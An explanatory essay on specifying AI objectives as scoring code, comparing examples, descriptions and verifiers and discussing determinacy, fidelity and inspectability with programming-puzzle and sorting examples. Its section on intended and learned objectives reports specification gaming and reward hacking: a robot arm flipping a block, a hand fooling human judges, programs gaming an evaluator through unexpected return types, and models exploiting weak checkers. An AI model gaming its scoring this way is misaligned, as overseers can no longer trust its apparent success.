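# Specifying AI Objectives as Scoring Code

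## Three ways to specify a task

An AI system can attempt a task only after someone has conveyed what counts as success. People do this in three main ways: they give examples of inputs with the outputs they want, describe the task in words, or write a program that scores the system's output. Scoring code is the source text of such a program, and it has become a standard tool for training and directing AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and a training algorithm strengthens whatever earned a high score. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers and sets the score has driven the recent progress of reasoning models.

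One beginner's exercise from the programming-contest site Codeforces exists in all three forms. In words, the task is to recover the message a man meant to type when both his hands were one key too far to the left or right. As an example, `s;;upimrrfod;pbr`, typed with the hands too far right, should become `allyouneedislove`. As code, the task is a two-line Python function that takes a proposed message, replaces each character with its right-hand neighbour on the keyboard, and returns True if the result equals the garbled text. *Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021) prints the contest version and the code version together, and simplifies the code so that the shift always goes right.

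### Examples, words and code in use

Programming by example is a branch of program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. The user gives input-output pairs and the software infers the rule. Schuster and colleagues mention text processing and robot navigation as applications, and they grant that the approach is convenient for end users. Someone who retypes two dates in the format she prefers never has to state the rule. But more than one rule fits any finite set of pairs. For example, an input of 2 with an output of 4 fits both doubling and squaring.

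Most people now direct AI systems by describing tasks in words, as they do in every chatbot prompt. These descriptions also leave gaps. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), which classifies how AI tools handle what their users want, separates gaps in the intent from gaps in its expression. A person who asks for a short summary may have no length in mind, or may have one in mind but not state it, and in both cases the system has to pick a length.

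One of the two main groups that use scoring code runs evolutionary searches. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, language models propose changes to a Python program, an evaluator scores every new version, and the better versions become the starting points for further changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. People who use AlphaEvolve rarely rely on code alone, although only the evaluator determines which programs win. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) lists three things they prepare: text that augments the prompt, a naive first program, and an evaluator that the system cannot modify.

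The other group trains models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where "verifiable" means that a program can check the answer. *ReSyn* (2026) gives the basic loop. Each training task pairs a question with a checking program. The model sees the question and produces several answers, the program returns 1 or 0 for each, and the update makes the answers that earned a 1 more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs, factual questions with a database behind them, and games as suitable domains. With the sign turned so that larger is better, its training objective is

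$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{verify}(y, y^*)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big].$$

Here $y$ is the model's answer and $y^*$ is a stored correct answer. The second term measures how far the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, has drifted from a reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the constant $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The checker in this formula needs an answer key, but some scoring code does not.

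A candidate is anything a system submits for scoring, such as an answer, a program, or a record of actions. The solver produces candidates, and it may be a language model, an agent that acts over many steps, or a blind search procedure. Scoring code computes a scoring function, which maps candidates to scores, and two quite different pieces of code can compute the same function. Scoring code that returns only pass or fail is a verifier, and the candidates it passes are its accepted set. A threshold can turn a graded score into a pass or fail. For problems such as finding a shortest path, Schuster and colleagues first solved the problem themselves to set a bound, then wrote a verifier that passes any path that beats it. They withheld their solution code from the solvers.

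### Two definitions of scoring code

The simplest published definition comes from *Programming Puzzles*, which introduced a collection of problems for testing programs that write programs. A puzzle is a verifier, and the solver receives its source. The easiest one reads:

```
def f1(y: str):
    return y[::-1] + "world" == "Hello world"
```

The solver has to find a string `y` that makes the function return True. The function reverses `y` with the Python expression `y[::-1]`, appends "world" and compares the result with "Hello world". The answer is `" olleH"`, which is "Hello" and a trailing space, reversed. Without the space, the function would produce "Helloworld" and return False.

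More generally the verifier has the form $f(y, x)$, where $x$ holds the data of the particular problem and $y$ is the candidate. For a puzzle about factoring, $x$ is a large number $n$, and the function checks that $y$ lies strictly between 1 and $n$ and divides it without remainder. The result $f(y,x)$ is 0 or 1, and $y$ is valid if the function outputs 1 within a fixed time. The accepted set is therefore

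$$\{\, y : f(y,x) = 1 \text{ within time } t \,\}.$$

The definition includes a time limit because some verifiers run the candidate. In one puzzle, the answer must be code that evaluates to its own text, and a bad candidate could loop forever. A solver may also submit a short program $g$ that generates the answer, so that $f(g(x), x)$ is True, which helps when the answer is a string a million characters long.

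Schuster and colleagues call such puzzles "objective", meaning that solvers can tell unambiguously, without an answer key, whether their own answers are valid. The theoretical counterpart is the complexity class NP, roughly the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly even where finding one is hard. The format excludes interactive tasks and those that depend on common sense or on what a picture shows. An objective puzzle may still fail to express what its author meant. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in a puzzle makes it unsolvable or lets in an unexpected solution, often a trivial one. They regard neither as a major problem, because the comparison between solvers stays fair. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but less reassuring for someone who needs to use the answer.

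Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, gave a definition with two parts. Their experiment had the language model GPT-4 rewrite, over several rounds, the very program that was calling it, so both the program and the model needed some way of knowing what counted as better. They defined a utility as a pair

$$u = (u_{\mathrm{func}},\, u_{\mathrm{str}}).$$

The first component of a utility is a function that assigns a bounded number to any candidate text. The function may involve chance, and the system can use it only as a black box, running it without being able to look inside. The second component is a text description of the function, which may be its source code. A task consists of a utility and a first attempt at a solution.

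The surrounding program pasted the description into its request to GPT-4, then called the function on each candidate GPT-4 returned and kept those that scored best. Zelikman and colleagues included the description to give GPT-4 the limits on running time and on the number of calls. They had first written those limits into the starting program, but later versions of the program dropped them. They also report that a purely English description led to fewer non-trivial improvements than source code did.

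The definition doesn't require the text to match the function. For one of the tasks, the paper's main text reports a score averaged over twenty problem instances, while the description in the appendix loops over three. A discrepancy like that probably does little harm, but it means that access to a description of the scoring code, even one written in Python, is weaker than access to the code that runs.

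### Calling a function and reading it

Suppose a solver could run the "Hello world" function but not see its source. Almost every call would return False, and each False would rule out only one of infinitely many strings. A solver that can read the source can work backwards to the answer without calling the function, because the source determines the result for every string, while a call gives the result for only one.

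Reading the scoring function also has limits. The factoring puzzle is one line long and fully visible, but reading it does not reveal a factor of the sixty-digit number it contains. Readers also make mistakes, especially with long programs, whereas calling the function returns its actual score. A solver with both kinds of access can form a theory of the scoring function from its text and test it by calling the function.

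Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, drew the distinction for reinforcement learning. They pointed out that someone has to program the reward function, yet the agent can usually only query it and cannot see the code. In their example, an agent moves around a grid of offices and gets a reward of 1 if it brings coffee to an office without stepping on decorations. An agent that can only query the reward gets 0 at every step until it completes the whole errand. They rewrote such rewards as small state machines, which are sets of stages with rules for moving between them. An agent with access to the state machine can use the errand's two stages, fetching and delivering, to work out what reward a given move would have earned at either stage. Their agents needed less experience to learn and ended with better policies. However, the agents used a structured form of the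 reward through purpose-built learning methods, which is quite different from a language model reading source code as text.

Current systems differ widely in the access they allow.

| Set-up | What the solver can read | What running the scoring code gives it |
|---|---|---|
| *Programming Puzzles* | The verifier's source | A verdict on any candidate it cares to test |
| STOP | A description, usually close to the source | A score for each call, within a budget |
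| *Reward Machines* | The stages and rules of the reward | A reward at every step |
| *ReSyn* | The question only | A 1 or 0 that drives the training update |

Evolutionary search usually gives the model a partial description of the scoring code, rather than the full source or nothing. The agent's instructions in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) include a task description and a statement that the agent will receive the evaluator's metrics after each submission, but the only files they list are the agent's own program and a workspace for analysis. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which used an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, explained the scoring function to the model in a message so that it would know what it was optimising, and used a separate fitness function to do the scoring. Zelikman and colleagues called this kind of partial description "grey-box". When GPT-4 was improving the improver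 program, they told it that the score was an average over a set of tasks but left out the tasks.

### Unit tests and reward models

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the output. A suite of unit tests is scoring code, since it takes a candidate program and returns pass or fail, but it usually consists of examples. If the suite contains the pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, any program $g$ with $g(x_i) = y_i$ for every $i$ passes, including one that only stores the $n$ answers in a table.

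Input-output pairs are ambiguous as a hint about which program the author wants, as examples always are. A test suite built from the same pairs definitely passes or fails every program, but it passes all programs that give the right outputs on the tested inputs, whatever they do on others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, describe a model that optimises a piece of code until it passes every supplied test and performs excellently on the benchmark, while a subtle bug remains on an input that no test covers. They add that this can happen without any deception by the model, because optimising an incomplete criterion is enough.

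Developers have two remedies. They can hold back a test that the solver neither sees nor optimises against, as many programming contests do. They can also replace the examples with a formal specification that covers all inputs. This approach has a long history in program synthesis, but Schuster and colleagues observe that writing and testing such specifications is often difficult.

A reward model is a neural network that has learned from human or AI judgements to produce scores. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes optimising models against learned human preferences as part of the usual way of aligning large systems. Like scoring code, a reward model with fixed weights returns a number for every candidate, but it is harder to read. The program that runs the network is much the same whatever the network rewards, and the preferences are in millions or billions of numerical weights.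 *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the corresponding argument for rule-based rewards, that a developer can reason about what the reward pushes the model towards because it is a known computation.

Scores also differ in how far they can be trusted. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, ranks learned verifiers below executable checks because the soundness of learned verifiers is "empirical rather than guaranteed". It also reports that agreement with the truth drops sharply once a reward is no longer mechanically checkable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* goes further and argues that a deterministic verifier can fail in only one way, by passing candidates that are incorrect. That failure can take many forms. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a small model trained against deliberately degraded checkers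 learned to exploit some of them. Hybrids also exist, since a scoring program can call a language model partway through.

### Intended, written and learned objectives

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their standard example is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. They suggest that a fuller specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that AlphaEvolve's users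 have met a newer version of the problem, in which candidate programs got falsely high scores from the evaluation function by returning an unexpected type of value.

Reward hacking is specification gaming that earns reward in reinforcement learning or was learned through it, although many researchers use the two terms interchangeably. Reward models can be hacked too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made the people judging it believe it had grasped the object.

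Writing for DeepMind in 2018, Ortega and Maini distinguished three kinds of specification, which help to locate where such failures arise. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is what the designer actually builds, and the revealed specification is the objective that an observer would infer from how the finished system behaves. Scoring code is usually only part of the design specification. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) also includes the training environment and the learning algorithm. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), on a mathematical project that used AlphaEvolve, makes the similar point that the meaning of a search result depends on the test set, the penalties, the tie-breakers and the stopping rule.

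Outer alignment is the match between what a system's designers want and the objective they train or tell it to pursue, which is the step from ideal to design. The Lego reward is a failure of outer alignment. Inner alignment is the match between the objective a system was trained on and the goal it actually pursues. Both terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which applies inner alignment only to trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach an objective, though later writers often use the term more loosely.

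Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner problem with a maze. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that has learned to seek doors therefore earns the same reward as one that has learned to seek red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first agent would go to a door and the second to a red object. The reward function contains no error, so inspecting its code would not reveal the problem.

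### Five questions about a specification

A specification is *determinate* if it determines how every candidate is judged. Scoring code comes closer to this than examples or descriptions do, but it can still fall short. For one task, Zelikman and colleagues published a utility function that draws its test cases at random and returns zero if the candidate takes longer than a tenth of a second, so the same candidate can score differently on two runs or two machines.

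A specification's *fidelity* is the degree to which it gives the verdicts its author wanted. A specification can have complete determinacy and very little fidelity. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua place proof checking at the high-fidelity end, because a sound checker applied to a precisely stated theorem accepts exactly what the mathematician wants, a valid proof. They place "drive safely and comfortably" at the low end, because nobody knows how to express that aim fully as a formula.

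The other three questions concern the people and systems that deal with the specification. *Inspectability* is how well a reader can predict the verdicts from the text, and it matters mainly to the people who have to approve a specification before anything optimises against it. *Visibility* is whether the solver may read the scoring code. The same code can help an engineer find a loophole and help a solver use it, so showing it to each needs a separate justification.

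The question of *adoption* is whether a trained system pursues the goal specified in the scoring code. It arises only where training is involved. It doesn't arise for an evolutionary search, which simply keeps the highest-scoring program. It does for a model trained by reinforcement learning, because the model carries whatever it has learned into situations where no scoring code is running.

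## What scoring code settles that examples and descriptions leave open

Schuster and colleagues wrote their puzzles as code partly because English and examples are ambiguous. Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, gave the same reason when they had a language model invent new puzzles. Their argument is about determinacy, and it has three premises:

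1. Examples fix verdicts only for the inputs they contain.
2. A description in words fixes a verdict only after someone has interpreted it.
3. A program that always halts and involves no chance returns one verdict for every candidate.

The first premise is true by simple counting. The other two are roughly true, with exceptions that matter in practice.

### Counting the functions that fit

A Boolean function of three bits takes three zeros or ones and returns a zero or a one. It has $2^3 = 8$ possible inputs and can return either value on each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ such functions. Each example with a new input halves the number of functions that fit all the examples, so five examples with different inputs leave $2^{8-5} = 8$ functions.

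Suppose the five examples are 000→0, 001→0, 010→0, 011→1 and 111→1, and call the bits a, b and c from left to right. The eight functions that fit these examples differ only on the other three inputs.

| Function | 100 | 101 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b and c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b, and also a or c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c, and also a or b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| At least two of the three | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b equals c, and the bits are not all 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
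| b if c is 1, otherwise a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c if b is 1, otherwise a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a, or else b and c | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column holds four zeros and four ones, so the examples alone give no information about any of the three missing inputs. However many examples there are, exactly half of the functions that fit them return 1 on any given input they don't cover. Only a list of the outputs for all eight inputs would determine the function, and such lists soon become impossible to write as inputs get longer. Seven-bit inputs already allow $2^{128}$ functions, and a program that takes whole numbers or text has infinitely many possible inputs.

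The same thing happens with arithmetic. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026), on searching for programs in a logic language, gives the examples 2→4, 3→9 and 4→16. A user would expect squaring, but $x^2 + (x-2)(x-3)(x-4)$ also fits, and it turns 5 into 31 instead of 25. According to the paper, programming-by-example systems typically return the first program they find that fits, and the user adds examples if it is the wrong one.

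### What picks one of the eight

People and machines learn from examples because they treat some of the functions that fit as more likely than others. Someone who saw the five examples above would probably guess "b and c" or "at least two of the three" well before "c if b is 1, otherwise a".

Designers of program synthesis systems build in such a preference deliberately. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of the field, calls ambiguity the main obstacle in programming by example. It describes ranking functions that favour the simplest or most likely program, and small special-purpose languages in which unlikely programs are hard to express. Some systems also look for an input on which the remaining programs disagree and ask the user for the right output. *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017) found that even for textbook exercises on strings, lists and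 streams, the space of valid programs often held thousands or tens of thousands, and the initial examples left a fair amount of ambiguity.

Neural networks are biased toward simple functions, although nobody designed them to be. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes an experiment with small networks that took seven bits and returned one. The experimenters set the weights at random and recorded which function each network computed. Complicated functions far outnumber simple ones, so picking uniformly from all the functions would almost always give a complicated one. The networks computed simple functions far more often than that. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes the bias as exponential and measures simplicity by how well the function's list of outputs compresses.

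Mingard and Skalse (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved an exact result for the perceptron, a single artificial neuron. If the weights are random and there is no threshold term, the probability that it returns 1 on exactly $t$ of the $2^n$ inputs is

$$P(t) = 2^{-n} \quad \text{for } 0 \le t < 2^n.$$

With three bits, the function that always returns 0 therefore has probability 1/8, compared with 1/256 if all 256 functions were equally likely.

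These results describe networks before training, and the bias depends on how the weights are initialized. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* also covers a "chaotic" limit in which every function becomes equally likely. A preference for simple functions helps only when the target function is simple. In the 2018 experiments, trained networks made more errors on unseen inputs as the target function became more complex. Many functions that people care about seem to be simple or structured, which is a large part of why examples work so well in practice.

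A solver can also use the fact that a person chose the examples. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) starts from a "literal" reader, which gives equal weight to every program that fits the examples. A pragmatic reader favors the programs that would have led a helpful person to pick those examples. If someone illustrates a text pattern with "aaa", the pattern is more likely to be "only the letter a" than "any letters", because a person who meant any letters would probably have shown a mixture.

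All of this makes a good guess more likely, but the specification still allows more than one function. Two solvers with different preferences can return different functions from the same five examples, both consistent with everything the user provided.

### Interpreting a description

Programming contests show how hard it is to remove ambiguity from prose. The organisers write a problem in English and judge entries with hidden tests, so the English has to match the tests exactly. Schuster and colleagues quote the rules of the ICPC, the main university contest, under which a contestant can claim that a problem is ambiguous. If the judges agree, they send everyone a clarification. Outside a contest, there may be no judge to ask. Schuster and colleagues give an example in which the coding assistant GitHub Copilot completes a function with an extra space that the user may not have wanted.

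Mathematicians state theorems exactly in English, so the second premise would be too strong if it meant that words are always vague. But somebody has to apply even an exact description to each candidate, and two readers may apply it differently without noticing. If the task also comes with unit tests, the tests may contradict the description, and the solver has to decide which to follow.

A language model can also judge candidates against a description. If its weights are fixed and it runs without randomness, it will return one judgment for each candidate, so the description and model together are as determinate as code. The user still cannot work out those judgments from the description alone, because they also depend on the model.

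### Whether code fixes every verdict

The third premise has two conditions, that the program halts and that it involves no chance. Real scoring code often breaks one of them.

Programmers deal with the first condition by adding a time limit. The formal definition of a puzzle limits the number of steps, so the speed of the computer makes no difference. In their experiments, Schuster and colleagues set the limit at one second on a particular Intel processor, so a verdict could depend on the machine. Programmers also need a rule for programs that crash or run out of time. In their theoretical analysis, Zelikman and colleagues scored every such failure 0, so even a text that isn't a valid program gets a score.

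If the scoring code draws random numbers, it determines only the probability of each score. The author can make the score repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random draws, but a solver that knows the seed could then prepare for those draws.

Code also needs an interpreter, which in this case is software. One of the published puzzles asks where two lines cross. A candidate answer is a pair of whole numbers. The code divides the first by the second to get $x$, then checks that $2x - 1$ and $x + 2021$ are within 0.00001 of each other. The correct $x$ is 2022, so the pair 2022 and 1 passes. Under Python 3, the pair 4045 and 2 gives 2022.5 and fails. Python 2 can run the same code if someone first removes the type labels, which it cannot read. It rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so 4045 and 2 gives 2022 and passes.

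The rules of the language are also written partly in prose. The *Introduction* to Python's reference manual says that the manual uses English for everything except syntax and lexical analysis (the splitting of text into symbols), which leaves room for ambiguity. It warns that someone who rebuilt Python from the manual alone would probably produce "quite a different language". In practice this rarely causes trouble, because people install the same software instead of rebuilding it from the manual.

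Finally, the visible function may be only part of the scoring code. One puzzle asks for a string in which "o" occurs 1,000 times and "oo" never occurs. A list of 1,000 separate "o" strings would also make the function return True. The list fails only because the surrounding program checks that the candidate is a string.

*Generating programming puzzles* (2022) notes in a footnote that code may contain helpful English comments, but only the code determines whether an answer is correct. Schuster and colleagues accidentally illustrate this in their appendix. They reprint the factoring puzzle with a comment asking for a "non-trivial" factor, but the code requires the factor to be greater than 0 instead of greater than 1, as in the original. The reprinted puzzle therefore accepts 1, which divides every integer.

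So the third premise holds for the whole scoring program taken together with a language version, a machine or a step limit, a random seed, and a rule for failures. An author who fixes all of these has a determinate specification.

### Sorting a list in three formats

A user who wants a program that sorts lists might give two examples, [3, 1, 2] → [1, 2, 3] and [5, 4] → [4, 5]. These show that the order is ascending, but not whether [2, 1, 2] should become [1, 2, 2] or [1, 2], since neither list has a repeated number. They also fit a program that ignores minus signs when it compares numbers.

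The instruction "sort this list" doesn't specify the direction or whether to keep duplicates. Most readers would choose ascending order and keep the duplicates out of habit. If the items are text, the reader also has to decide whether "10" comes before "9".

A first attempt at a verifier might check that no item is larger than the next. Here `x` is the original list and `y` is the candidate:

```
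def f(y, x):
    return all(y[i] <= y[i + 1] for i in range(len(y) - 1))
```

This settles the direction, and it returns True or False for every list of numbers. But it never looks at `x`. The empty list has no neighbouring items to compare, so it passes whatever the original list was. A second version also checks that both lists contain the same items the same number of times:

```
from collections import Counter

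def f(y, x):
    in_order = all(y[i] <= y[i + 1] for i in range(len(y) - 1))
    return in_order and Counter(y) == Counter(x)
```

For the original list [3, 1, 2, 1], the two versions give these verdicts:

| Candidate | Checks order only | Checks order and items |
|---|---|---|
| [ ] | True | False |
| [1, 2, 3] | True | False |
| [3, 2, 1, 1] | False | False |
| [1, 1, 2, 3] | True | True |

Both versions are determinate, but the first is plainly wrong. The second is right if the author wants to keep duplicates and wrong if the author wants them removed, because it rejects [1, 2, 3]. The author's wishes affect the second version's fidelity but not whether it is determinate.

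Although the vague English instruction leaves the sort direction open, it is better than the first verifier at ruling out an empty list. No competent reader would respond with one, because readers fill gaps in a description with what they know about sorting. The computer runs the verifier without that knowledge.

Formal specifications have the same weakness. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, asked language models to write programs along with machine-checked proofs that the programs met a formal specification. A few of the specifications had trivial solutions. Some were incomplete because the people who wrote them left out parts of the English description, and others because a language model lost details when translating them into another formal language. When the researchers checked a sample of successful solutions by hand, they found that roughly 9%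 of the specifications were too weak.

Authors can look for this problem by deliberately trying wrong answers. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) uses a variant of the task that sorts the items at positions divisible by three in ascending order and leaves the rest in place. Readers of the English description need to know that programmers count from zero, so the first item is among those to sort. The formal version requires that the output contain the same items as the input, that the other positions be unchanged, and that the items at the chosen positions be in order. To test a specification, the researchers alter a correct output and ask a language model to prove that the altered output still meets the specification. If the model succeeds, the specification is too permissive.

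### One verdict or one answer

A determinate verifier may accept many answers. Any non-trivial factor solves the factoring puzzle, for example. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, set a stricter standard for a programming language in which people write only specifications and a language model writes the programs. If $q(x, o)$ means that output $o$ meets the specification for a permitted input $x$, the model has to prove that

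$$q(x, o_1) \wedge q(x, o_2) \implies o_1 = o_2,$$

so that no input has two acceptable outputs. It also has to prove that every permitted input has at least one.

Their specification of sorting has the same two conditions as the second verifier above. For whole numbers, it allows exactly one output. For a list of people sorted by age, it would allow more than one if two people were the same age, because they could go in either order. The author would then have to add a rule for ties, which she might not otherwise have thought about.

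Henniger and colleagues tested the language on a Sudoku solver, a compression program and an interpreter for a small programming language. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each completed all 256 required programs and proofs. The specifications fixed every output but not the running time. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, one optimised solver took 0.13 seconds and the other took 47.8 seconds.

### Results with and without English

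Schuster and colleagues measured how much an English description adds to code. They gave 397 puzzles to Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, along with five solved puzzles as a guide. In one condition the puzzles came as code alone, and in the other they also had English descriptions. These are the shares that the larger version of Codex solved:

| Tries per puzzle | Code alone | Code and English |
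|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 18.3% |
| 10 | 36.7% | 48.7% |
| 1,000 | 75.3% | 79.8% |

The paper's main result is that Codex, when given English descriptions of the puzzles, solved up to 18% of them in one try and 80% in 1,000 tries. The descriptions cannot have changed which answers were correct, because the code decided that with or without them. They made correct answers easier to find, especially when Codex had only a few tries.

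Even the code-only condition contained some English, in variable names and error messages. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver has to move a stack of disks without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Codex solved it in about 0.03% of its attempts. After the researchers renamed the variable `num_disks` to `n` and deleted the message "bigger disk on top", Codex no longer solved it at all, although the code accepted exactly the same solutions as before. Schuster and colleagues suggest that the changes weakened the association with the famous puzzle.

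In a small study, people solved most of the puzzles they were given from code alone. The 21 participants, all employees of a software company, had six minutes per puzzle and solved an average of 24.6 out of 30. Codex needed 1,000 tries per puzzle to match the less experienced half of the participants.

These figures date from 2021, and newer models seem to need English descriptions less. Bursuc and colleagues added descriptions to one set of formal specifications and found no significant improvement. Of 157 tasks in the language Dafny, 87.3% were solved by at least one of nine models without descriptions, and 86.6% with them. However, the tasks also required proofs, which were the hard part for the models, and describing the program does little to help with those.

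Zelikman and colleagues made the opposite comparison when they replaced source code with English. They report a drop in non-trivial improvements but not its size, and the English may have omitted details that the source contained. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that source code guides a solver better. It doesn't bear on determinacy, because the program called the real scoring function in both cases.

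Haluptzok and colleagues come closer to measuring how much it helps to have code decide whether an answer is correct. They had Codex write a million puzzles with solutions and used them to train a smaller model. Each puzzle included code that checked its solutions, so no person had to judge them. The smaller model solved 38.2% of a separate set of test puzzles within 100 tries when trained only on solutions that passed this check, 21.5% when trained on a million unchecked puzzle-solution pairs, and 7.5% without the extra training.

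### Tasks that do not fit the format

Schuster and colleagues list four kinds of task that make poor puzzles. The first is translation, their term for turning steps described in English into a program. Words are the natural format for this kind of task because the description already is the task, and a verifier would have to repeat the steps in its own code or fall back on examples.

The second kind depends on reasoning that is hard to express as a check. Their example is the probability of rolling a total of 350 with 100 dice. A function can easily compare a candidate answer with the right number, but it must then contain or compute that number, and a solver that can read the function could copy the answer.

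The third kind, "soft" tasks, depend on common sense, on knowledge of names and dates, or on what an image shows. Examples work much better than scoring code for these. Nobody knows how to write a short program that recognises a cat, but a neural network can learn to do so from labelled photographs, because of the same kind of preference that picks one of the eight Boolean functions. Descriptions also work for many soft tasks. An instruction such as "write a polite reply" can be brief because people and language models have already learned a great deal about politeness. Language models can now write verifiers from such descriptions, but they have to interpret the words to write the code.

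The last kind is interactive tasks. A puzzle function receives one finished answer, so it can't respond to a solver's moves or questions. Scoring code in general doesn't have this limit, because a program can also score a record of actions. Schuster and colleagues also converted some games into puzzles. In Mastermind, one player guesses another's hidden code. In their version, the solver submits a complete winning strategy, with a next guess for every possible response.

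Such conversions can change the task. Factoring a number normally means finding all its prime factors, so a verifier would have to test whether each factor is prime. Schuster and colleagues ask for any non-trivial factor instead. This is a fair substitute, since a solver could repeat the step on each factor it finds. Still, they acknowledge that many of their puzzles capture the original problem "in spirit, if not exactly". Someone who describes a task in conversation needs substitutes less, because the solver can ask questions, such as whether the list should be in ascending or descending order.

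## What reading the scoring code reveals and what it hides

A reader can see all of a verifier's text, which is finite and often only a line or two long, but the accepted set can be infinite. The text of a determinate verifier fixes the whole set, but a person can know the text by heart and still know little about the set. Inspectability depends on how much of the set a reader can work out from the text.

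In the "Hello world" puzzle a reader can work out everything, because exactly one string passes. Most scoring code is less obliging.

### One line of code and two unknown numbers

The factoring puzzle in *Programming Puzzles* is almost as short:

```
def f3(d: int, n=100433627766186892221372630609062766858404681029709092356097):
    return 1 < d < n and n % d == 0
```

The expression `n % d` is the remainder from dividing `n` by `d`. The line fully defines the accepted set without listing any of its members. Here `n` equals $(2^{89}-1)(2^{107}-1)$, and both factors are prime, so exactly two candidates pass.

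A modern computer can easily factor a sixty-digit number. Stamm-Wilbrandt reports a time of about one second for a 59-digit number on a desktop processor. When Schuster and colleagues repeat the puzzle in an appendix, they print one of the factors in a comment as a joking hint.

With a larger `n`, nobody can list the answers that the same line of code accepts. RSA-260 is a 260-digit number from a series of public factoring challenges, and Cook's *New RSA number factored* describes it as the product of two large primes. Until Eric Lu factored it in September 2026, anyone reading a verifier for it could tell that exactly two candidates would pass, but nobody had published either one. Scientific American pointed out that confirming Lu's answer took one division. The largest number in the series has 617 digits, and its factors remain unknown.

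A reader who has to approve a verifier needs to know whether anything unwanted passes, and seldom needs a list of everything that does. For factoring, she can tell from the code even when `n` is enormous, because everything that passes divides `n`, and a divisor is what the author asked for. If a verifier checks only whether a list is in order, a reader can name thousands of lists that pass and may still overlook that the empty list passes too.

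### Why no procedure can check all scoring code

A program that could determine whether anything can pass a given verifier would be useful. This is easy for factoring, since a computer can quickly test whether `n` is prime, and if it isn't, a factor must exist. For puzzles in general, Schuster and colleagues show that the question is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it, so a fast method for solving it would also solve every other problem in NP quickly.

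Their proof takes as input a verifier $f$, its data $x$ and a step limit $t$. They write $t$ as a row of $t$ marks, so that running $f$ for $t$ steps counts as quick relative to the length of the input. The question is in NP because anyone who has a passing candidate can demonstrate it by running $f$ for at most $t$ steps. It is also as hard as anything in NP, because every problem in NP comes with a program that checks proposed solutions quickly, and that program is already a verifier. A well-known example is Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula becomes a puzzle with hardly any rewriting:

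```
def f(x: List[bool]):
    return (x[0] or not x[7] or x[17]) and ...
```

A reader can understand each bracket and have no idea whether any choice of values satisfies all of them together.

Searching for loopholes is difficult for the same reason. Suppose an auditor can write a quick test, `bad(y)`, that recognises unwanted candidates. Then `f(y, x) and bad(y)` is another puzzle, and the loophole exists only if it has a solution. A fast method that worked for every such search would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Often the auditor cannot write `bad(y)` at all, because if she could, the author would probably have put it in the verifier.

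NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and Schuster and colleagues warn that it doesn't mean every puzzle is hard. They converted the factoring puzzle into a logical formula with 113,878 variables and 454,633 terms. Any natural conversion would also discard the comment that gives away the answer, so a puzzle that is trivial for a person reading the text can become hard for a program working on the formula.

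Without a step limit the situation is worse. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how someone has written it. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. "Accepts at least one candidate", "rejects the empty list" and "accepts the same candidates as this other verifier" are all properties of this kind. A short construction shows why the theorem holds for the first of them. Take any program `P` and write:

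```
def f(y):
    P()
    return True
```

`f` accepts everything if `P` finishes and nothing if `P` runs forever. A procedure that could determine whether `f` accepts anything could therefore determine whether `P` finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

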